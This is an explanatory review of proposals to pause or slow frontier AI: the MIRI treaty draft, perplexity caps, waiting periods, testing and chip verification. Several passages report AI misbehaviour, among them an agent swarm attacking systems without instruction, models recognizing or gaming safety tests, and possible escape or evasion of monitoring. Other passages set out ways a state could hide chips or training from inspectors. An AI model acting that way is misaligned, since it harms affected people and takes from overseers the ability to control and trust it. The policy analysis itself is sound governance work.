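*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) turns the idea of an early limit into a draft treaty. The treaty would forbid large training runs and much AI research until superintelligence is no longer so dangerous to build, which could take decades. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic want milder limits that slow AI development without stopping it. The table lists the main options, from strictest to mildest.

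| Limit on | What it stops | What it leaves free | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute and AI research** | Large new models and better ways to train them | Existing models and specialized AI | Hide chips or do research in secret |
| **Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text** | Better pretraining, the first stage of training | Later stages of training | Put more effort into the later stages, or make the score look worse |
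| **AI's role in AI research** | Very fast recursive self-improvement | Research by people and older models | Blur the point at which a new model is finished |
| **Release of untested models** | Sale of models that fail safety tests | Training, and use inside the company | Keep the model in-house |
| **Particular uses** | Help with biological weapons, for example | Everything else | Misuse AI in secret |

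An agreement could also forbid superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban that would be lifted only with scientific agreement and public support, but it doesn't specify which projects would have to stop. Nobody can inspect a data centre for a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, so governments would have to limit something they can measure before it is built.

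### Banning large training runs

The MIRI draft mainly limits training compute. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors would monitor those runs. Smaller runs would need no permission. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had already proposed a treaty with a global compute cap in 2023.

The cap is low by current standards. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train R1, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 to train its open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, and setting the cap too high could be disastrous.

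The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one place outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10^15 useful operations per second, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in a week but need two years to reach 10^24. A hundred such clusters could reach 10^24 in a week if their owner could link them efficiently. The cap therefore depends on governments knowing where most of the world's advanced chips are.

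### Banning research

A compute cap would not be enough by itself, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without permission.

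Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute required by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that the cap would hardly limit it.

The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or violations harder to detect. Even the monitored training runs could use only approved methods.

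The research ban would have to be very effective to support a pause of several decades. If it only halved the rate of progress, the compute required would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in a little over eight years. If it cut the rate by 90%, the same drop would take about 42 years. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, which makes an effective ban more plausible. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

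People could keep using existing models, including those trained with more compute than the cap would allow. Developers could also build new AI for specific purposes, such as self-driving cars.

### What the drafters themselves doubt

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such an agreement, so they suggest starting with openness and confidence-building measures. They also worry that a state could hide a project, and that AI may come to depend less on large training runs. OpenAI's o-series models, for example, give better answers when they use more computing power on a question.

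Their doubts about timing now look the most serious. They wanted a halt before AI could do much of the work of AI research. After that point, governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which would require more intrusive measures.

That point may already have come. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The MIRI draft would leave this year's models in use, and a secret project could use them to look for training methods that need less compute. Governments adopting the draft now would probably have to add limits on using AI for AI research.

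### Limiting how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's leaders would let companies keep making models more capable, but only up to an agreed limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

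Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that it has not seen before. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities of p1, p2 and so on up to pn, its perplexity is

(p1 × p2 × … × pn)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity. Researchers often use pretraining loss instead, which is the logarithm of perplexity and ranks models in the same order.

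OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed this measure eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict text, and that most other techniques only make use of it.

Limiting perplexity has one clear advantage over limiting compute. If a company learns to train an equally good model with a third of the compute, it can use the saving to build a better one under a compute cap, but not under a limit on perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who for this reason thinks perplexity is much better than compute alone.

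### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's pretraining loss. But he objected that loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as coding and get rewards for doing them well.

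*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives his examples from OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also compares GPT-4o with o3.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| **o1** | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| **o3** | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
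| **GPT-4.5** | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz sees a similar pattern in OpenAI's figures, which show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would therefore have allowed most of the company's progress in that time. OpenAI's pretraining has improved a lot since GPT-5.2, so a limit would probably slow the company more today.

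Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how fast progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity after pretraining, capability rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, two years of progress would take almost four. Ivanov is unsure whether it would, especially once a cap made later training the main way to improve. Companies would then have a strong reason to put more effort into that training, so the slowdown could be smaller.

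Kaplan also thinks a shift towards reinforcement learning could make misalignment more likely. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of environments where its models practise tasks, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan warns that companies could also cheat, with almost no downside, by changing their training in ways that raise the loss without weakening the model.

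Companies' figures are hard to compare even if nobody cheats, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that each could compress it to 260 bits. If one company divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 100, the first model has a perplexity of 4 and the second about 6. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but differences in training data would still affect the scores.

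It is also unclear where to set the first limit. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity, so companies would not know in advance what a model just beyond the limit could do. Altman and Brockman say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but Constantin points out that they don't propose a number or say who would check it.

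Besides a model's loss, Kaplan wants companies to track its overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These three measures are closer to the actual dangers than loss is, but they are harder to reduce to a single number that rivals would accept.

### Slowing AI's work on its successors

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but he now wants companies to limit the speed of progress. He was alarmed by the recent acceleration and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

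In September he proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei's November essay adds a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

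Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI would reach a critical level six generations after recursive self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days, one per generation, would add only 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

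The effect would also depend on how long a generation takes. A 14-day wait adds about 8% to a six-month generation but almost half to a one-month generation. The rule would slow development most when AI was improving fastest and people were most at risk of losing control. But people and older models could continue the research during each wait. A company might also avoid the wait by continuously improving one model instead of training a new one.

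### Testing models and banning uses

Testing before release interferes less with development. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (June 2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing and a legal power to block dangerous deployments. According to a summary on besthub.dev, the tests would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies that had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Independent testers would look for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

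A company could therefore sell a model ten times the size of the MIRI cap if the model passed the tests. If the tests applied only before release, the company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without passing them. This gap is serious because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor, and a misaligned model might escape before release.

Governments could also ban particular uses of AI, such as designing biological weapons or launching nuclear weapons without human approval, without limiting the models themselves. Rivals might agree to this sooner than to the other limits because they would give up little. A ban could reduce misuse, but it would not restrain an AI system that had stopped obeying people.

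### What would end a limit

A waiting period ends on a fixed date, whether or not the model is safe. An agreement can instead require evidence of safety, but then its members have to decide what evidence is good enough.

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift their ban once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over many years and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI. A single project under global monitoring might then proceed cautiously. Leaders could add further conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment.

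They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short. A longer list of conditions for lifting the ban makes a premature end less likely, but gives a country that benefits from the ban more excuses to prolong it. The United States and China would initially make up the council governing the agreement, so a dispute between them about whether it was safe to proceed could leave the ban in place indefinitely or make it collapse.

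### How far current methods can show that AI is safe

Recent reviews by METR suggest that researchers are far from having the necessary evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The case consists of eight main claims, including that the models probably don't have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely.

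Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

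Evidence that a model is too weak to be dangerous cannot justify building a much stronger one. The review therefore gives some support for using the models of July 2026, but very little for lifting a limit on superintelligence.

The review was fairly brief, and METR wrote it using only an internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. Examples missing from the public version of the report made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested, so a foreign government that relied on that evidence might have been too optimistic.

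A model can pass a weak safety test and still have a substantial chance of being dangerous. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test passes 95% of safe models but also half of dangerous ones. A model that passes still has a 12% chance of being dangerous. The test would have to catch more than 96% of dangerous models to bring that chance below 1%. Nobody knows what share of dangerous superintelligent systems a test would catch, because there has not yet been such a system to test.

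Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that training may simply have taught models to do well on alignment tests. She says researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control.

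Measuring capability also leaves room for disagreement. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If a company and a friendly evaluator can disagree about this, rival governments could too.

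When the evidence is unclear, a waiting period lets development resume because no one has found a problem, whereas the MIRI draft keeps it banned because researchers haven't shown that it is safe. With today's methods, a waiting period alone could let many dangerous models through, and the MIRI draft would let almost no models through.

### Whether a pause would store up a sudden jump

Critics object that progress could build up during a pause and then arrive all at once. Lorica reports that Anthropic raised a version of this concern, warning that companies under a pretraining limit could spend the time finding better ways to train models. When the limit ended, they could use all those improvements together, leaving society less time to adapt than if progress had been steady.

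The jump when a compute cap ends could be very large. If training methods became three times as efficient each year during a five-year cap, the first large run afterwards would be equivalent to a run today with 243 times as much compute. More and better chips would increase the jump further. If a research ban cut the rate of improvement by nine tenths, training would become only 1.7 times as efficient over the five years.

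The research ban in the MIRI draft is therefore a good answer to this objection, as long as the ban works. A limit on compute or perplexity alone lacks this protection. Governments could also raise the cap gradually, perhaps threefold at a time, and study each new generation before allowing the next. But this requires the agreement to survive, and if it collapsed, rivals could start racing again with everything they had learned or developed in secret.

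The jump would be less dangerous if safety research had advanced more than AI capabilities. Amodei argues that this is a better reason to slow down now than it was in 2023, when models were too weak to act as agents or deceive people in significant ways. Today's models give researchers much more to study. But waiting for such models also adds risk, because the models that are most useful to study are also more dangerous.

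### Whether limits would concentrate power

An agreement to prevent superintelligence could give governments a lot of power. The MIRI draft would require them to track chips and monitor training runs and researchers, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse this power. They argue that the alternative is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history.

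This reply is strong if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon and remain under somebody's control. It is weaker if superintelligence proves much harder to build than expected, because people would then have accepted decades of surveillance for little benefit. Governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research, but AI chips and AI researchers are a much larger part of ordinary business. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards.

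Limits could also protect the countries and companies that are already ahead. Under the MIRI draft, the owners of today's largest models could keep using them, while nobody else could train a model of the same size. Axios expected even Amodei's milder plan for mandatory testing to bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. Governments could reduce this advantage by giving other countries access to existing models and computing power. The MIRI draft already offers access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as an incentive to join.

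### The benefits a pause would delay

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right about what AI can do, a long pause could lead to many deaths even if it worked perfectly.

Suppose superintelligence would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. Each year of delay would then mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the world's population. If only people alive today count, a ten-year pause would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by about four percentage points to save more lives than it lost, and a twenty-year pause by about eight. The required reduction would be much smaller if future generations also counted.

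On these assumptions, researchers who put the risk of extinction at 1% could therefore reasonably oppose a ten-year pause, while those who put it at 10% could support one if they expected it to at least halve that risk. The calculation also probably overstates the harm of a pause. People could still use existing AI for medical research and build specialized systems for it, both of which the MIRI draft would allow. But nobody knows how many of the cures Amodei hopes for would need more capable general-purpose AI.

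## Checking that the limits are kept

Neither the United States nor China would take the other's word that it was keeping to an agreement. Each would want evidence from the other while revealing as few of its own secrets as possible. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examined how far verification could satisfy both wishes. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that companies could train large models across many small data centres and that armed forces would use AI for secret work. They judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort.

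It is especially hard for a government to prove that it has no secret data centre, however many compliant ones it shows inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) therefore divides the work into three jobs: finding existing chips, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and checking what those sites do with them. The table sets out the main methods. Its readiness column draws on Harack and colleagues and on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature.

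| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | Secrets at risk | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip registers and sales records** | Who owns most chips | Smuggled or undeclared chips | Size of company and military stocks | Records exist, but no full register |
| **Supply-chain tracking** | Where new chips go | Chips already sold | Customers and production plans | Partly |
| **Satellite images and power data** | Sites above about 10 megawatts (MW) | Small or disguised sites | Few | Yes |
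| **Site inspections** | How many chips a site has, and whether they are on | What the chips compute between visits | Layout, equipment, military work | Yes |
| **Recording network traffic** | What a declared site computed | Undeclared sites | Models and data, if the protection fails | Needs months or years of work |
| **Meters built into chips** | How much each chip computes | Older chips | Anything a hidden function could leak | Needs 5.5 to 8 years |
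| **Interviews and informants** | Secret projects and research | What loyal or frightened staff hide | Anything the staff know | Yes |

### The size of the task

Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million worldwide. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total, according to Epoch AI. Customs records in Epoch AI's *AI chips* suggest that 72% of the computing power supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself. Total computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year.

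The biggest sites are impossible to hide. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2 had about 946 MW and OpenAI's site at Abilene about 824 MW. Sites below 100 MW are harder to find, and together they can use significant power. A search of China would also have to look for smaller sites, because Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

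### Finding the chips that already exist

Each government would start by ordering owners to declare their chips. The other side would then compare the declarations with sales records, customs data and company accounts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Chinese owners hold another 1.1 million, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that more work would leave only around a million chips without a known owner. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. When Epoch AI searched for large data centres, the buildings it identified held only 15% of the world's chips.

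Smuggling shows how badly the records can fail. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* points to a suspicious gap in trade figures. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In September 2026, C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, some through universities.

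Smugglers may also have fooled inspectors. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026 over an alleged scheme to divert servers worth $2.5 billion. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports a further allegation from December that the smugglers used replica servers to pass US inspections after shipping the real ones to China. An inspector who only counts servers would miss this, so inspections have to include tests of the hardware.

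These are failures of export controls, which China has no interest in enforcing. Under an agreement, the Chinese government would have to declare the chips itself, and it could offer their owners an amnesty. But if it declared 600,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, American officials could not tell whether that was all of them or fewer than half.

### Following new chips

New chips are easier to track because few factories can make them. Besides TSMC and ASML, the industry depends on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only producers of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it through packaging and shipping to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient today. In the worst case, governments could halt production, and nobody could currently build a secret factory for chips this advanced.

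Trusted servers could also check roughly where a chip is. A server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down its position. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than a million dollars over several years, using security features that H100s already have. But Scher and colleagues warn that owners of existing chips could refuse to install the software.

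Existing chips remain a risk even if new ones are tracked. Suppose a million of today's 20 million H100-equivalents are missing. If the total grows 2.6-fold in a year, the missing share falls from 5% to about 2%, but whoever has those chips can still train as large a model as before. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to search for existing chips as well, rather than rely on owners to come forward.

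### Seeing data centres from outside

Analysts can search satellite images for data centres without anyone's permission. They look for cooling equipment, because chips turn their electricity into heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs large cooling towers or chillers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognized every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but none of the smaller ones.

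Electricity records can help find data centres, because a data centre draws a steady load day and night, unlike most buildings. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have steady loads, and outsiders need the power company's cooperation to get the records. Worldwide there are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

The next table shows how much computation a hidden site could do if each H100-equivalent performs 10^15 useful operations per second. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

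| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible sign | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 100 MW | A very large site | 3 hours | 12 days |
| **10,000** | 10 MW | Unusual cooling equipment | 28 hours | 4 months |
| **1,000** | 1 MW | Ordinary chillers | 12 days | 3 years |
| **100** | 0.1 MW | Almost none | 4 months | 32 years |

Observation from outside therefore works much better for a limit near today's largest runs than for the 10^24 cap in the MIRI draft, which a single container could break in four months. Concealment makes detection even harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. But their detection limit of 10 MW comes from one study that used public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

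### Going inside

Site inspections need no new technology. Inspectors can compare the chips with the register, trace the cables and install tamper-proof cameras. They can also carry out challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. But inspectors cannot be everywhere, and governments may refuse to let them into military sites.

Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can see the chips without seeing, for example, new weapons. They also suggest research on data centres in containers. Inspectors would check and seal a container, and the armed forces could then move it to a secret location.

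Inspectors can already confirm that chips are switched off, so they could verify a complete shutdown of known data centres today, but not an agreement that allows some uses and forbids others. A complete shutdown would be very disruptive, because people would lose AI services they already depend on. Better verification would make a pause easier to trust and less disruptive, because permitted services could keep running.

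### Confirming what the chips are doing

A simple check is to look at a data centre's power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software using these signals has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy. But the operators in those tests were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tried to fool the software by making training look like something else.

Meters built into the chips would be harder to fool. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that another 4 years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. Harack and colleagues also point out that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China could not rule out that an American meter was also a spying device.

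They see more promise in devices outside the chips. Older factories could make these, both sides could inspect them, and a serious effort might produce them within months. The process would work like this:

1. Inspectors check the hardware and make sure that all network traffic passes through recording devices.
2. The devices produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that do not reveal the data but would no longer match if anyone changed it.
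3. The owner sends the data and code, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the data matches the commitments and test whether the work was allowed, for example by repeating parts of it.
5. Only the result of the test leaves the neutral data centre.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the recording step without requiring a processor both sides trust. The method provides raw evidence of what the chips did, but other tools still have to determine whether the work followed the rules. Installing it in every large data centre would be a much bigger job than building a prototype, and Harack and colleagues do not know what it would cost.

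Confidential computing, a feature of some existing AI chips, could also produce the same commitments without new recording devices. It keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner while proving which program ran. But according to Ansari, it does not yet work across many chips at once, and frontier training uses thousands.

The checks also have to be frequent. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents performs about 3 × 10^27 operations a year, so a forbidden run of 10^24 takes up only 0.03% of its work. If inspectors check n random samples and a fraction f of the work is forbidden, their chance of hitting it is

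1 − (1 − f)^n

For a 95% chance, they would need about 9,500 samples a year from that one site, which computers could manage but human inspectors could not.

### Asking people

Scher and colleagues want inspectors to interview AI researchers regularly, and governments to protect and reward informants. People can reveal what satellites can't detect, such as a project's purpose. Governments could also set up interviews much faster than new hardware. But Harack and colleagues advise against relying on interviews alone, because staff may lie and a rival's interviewers could learn valuable secrets.

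Informants are most useful against large projects. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1% chance per year of reporting it. A project with 200 people then has an 87% chance of exposure within a year, but one with 20 people has only an 18% chance. In a police state the chance per person may be far lower, since it is hard to protect informants who still live under the government they exposed. AI that can do research also lowers the chance of exposure, because a secret project then needs fewer people.

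### How a fixed limit weakens

Perfect monitoring would not stop better training methods from weakening a fixed limit. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, then after t years a cap of 10^24 FLOP permits what once took

10^24 × r^t

At the threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues assume, the cap would permit after two years what once took 9 × 10^24. The latest published estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), is slightly higher, at a factor of 3.22 a year with a 90% range of 1.54 to 6.75. It is based on the falling price of running open-weight models, after removing the effect of better hardware, but it is close to older estimates for training.

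Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses that the rate is around 10 when all stages of training are counted, and says anything from 2 to 50 would be unsurprising. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an earlier model. The table applies each rate for two years. Its last column gives the size of the site that could then do what takes 10,000 H100-equivalents today, assuming chips do not improve.

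| Estimate | Yearly rate | What a 10^24 cap permits after two years | Site needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scher and colleagues** | 3 | 9 × 10^24 | 1,100 H100-equivalents |
| **October 2026 estimate** | 3.22 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 960 |
| **Epoch AI** | 10 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 100 |
| **MIRI** | 60 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 3 |

At the October rate, a site that satellites can find today would shrink within two years to one that looks like an ordinary commercial building. At Epoch AI's rate, it would fit into a container, and the cap would permit models as capable as those that took 10^26 FLOP to train. Governments could lower the cap to keep up, but then they would have to find and monitor ever smaller groups of chips.

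The highest rates may overstate the danger at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the most advanced models improved mainly because developers used more compute, and that advances shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient over the whole period studied. The compute needed for more modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. A cap could therefore slow the leaders considerably but do little to stop others from reaching a level the leaders have already passed, so it would come too late if that level is already dangerous.

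How fast efficiency would improve under a cap is also uncertain. Epoch AI's author suspects that some improvements work much better in very large training runs, which a cap would prevent. But others probably come from better training data, including text written by stronger models. In one early case, developers trained a small model to imitate a larger one and kept 97% of its ability with 3% of the compute. Developers could keep training small models this way on the output of models that the MIRI draft leaves in use, unless the research ban stopped them.

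### What chips cannot show

A new training method can begin as a few lines of code, and researchers may be able to test it on too few chips for anyone to notice. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that verifying a research ban would be as hard as inspecting military sites, because a government that refuses access to secret data centres is likely to refuse access to secret research too. Few people can do the most advanced research, so foreign governments might notice if several of these researchers disappeared from public life at once, at least until AI could do the research instead.

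Developers could also spread training over many sites. The MIRI draft leaves 16-chip clusters unmonitored, and 625 of them would match one 10 MW data centre. Linking them over the internet used to be far too slow for training large models, but Ansari notes that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, at ordinary internet speeds. These models are small by frontier standards, but large companies are working on similar methods. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled state might be able to disguise it.

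Existing models are an even harder problem. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett points out that a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, so a government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove it. Once a developer has published the weights, thousands of people may have them.

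Anyone with the weights can also improve the model, often with far less compute than its original training. Ansari lists several ways around such a training limit, including further training below the threshold and giving the model more compute for each question. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that testing a rival's public AI products would not reveal secret uses, such as cyberattacks or unsafe research.

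If developers released the weights of a dangerous model, governments would have to monitor every group of chips able to run it. They would be looking for sites smaller than a shipping container among millions of ordinary buildings that use as much electricity. This problem may arise soon after the first dangerous model is built, because the most capable open-weight models are now only months behind the leading models.

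## Making cheating unprofitable

No court or police force can make the United States and China keep an agreement, so it will last only if each expects to do worse by cheating than by complying. Detecting cheating achieves little unless the other side can respond in time and in a way that hurts the cheater.

### When repeated play is enough

Governments deal with each other year after year, so one that cheats now can expect to lose the other's cooperation later. The payoffs in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma can illustrate how much this discourages cheating. A state gets 4 by racing alone, 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. Their argument covers a single round and depends only on the ranking of the payoffs, so the thresholds below are an illustration and not their result.

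Suppose a state gives the next round a weight of δ relative to the present one, where a δ close to 1 means that it is patient. Once either state cheats, both race forever. Holding back is worth 3 in every round, while cheating is worth 4 once and 2 from then on. Holding back is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. A state only has to care about the next round half as much as about this one.

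But this assumes that there is always a next round in which to punish the cheat. Suppose instead that one round of cheating has a chance q of winning for good, after which the cheat gets 4 forever. The condition becomes

δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − q))

The table also shows the smallest penalty that would deter a state with a δ of 0.9 from cheating. Others would have to impose this penalty in each round after a failed attempt, on top of the harm from the race itself.

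| Chance that cheating wins for good (q) | Patience needed without penalties (δ) | Penalty per round needed if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 0.50 | None |
| **30%** | 0.71 | None |
| **50%** | No patience is enough | 0.2 |
| **80%** | No patience is enough | 3.6 |
| **90%** | No patience is enough | 9.1 |

The penalties grow quickly because a cheater that wins never suffers them. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes two gunslingers with the same problem. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting every day doesn't deter either of them, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

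The limits are less strict if governments fear the race more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a joint race from 2 to 1 to account for its dangers. A patient state could then resist the temptation to cheat until q reached two thirds rather than one half.

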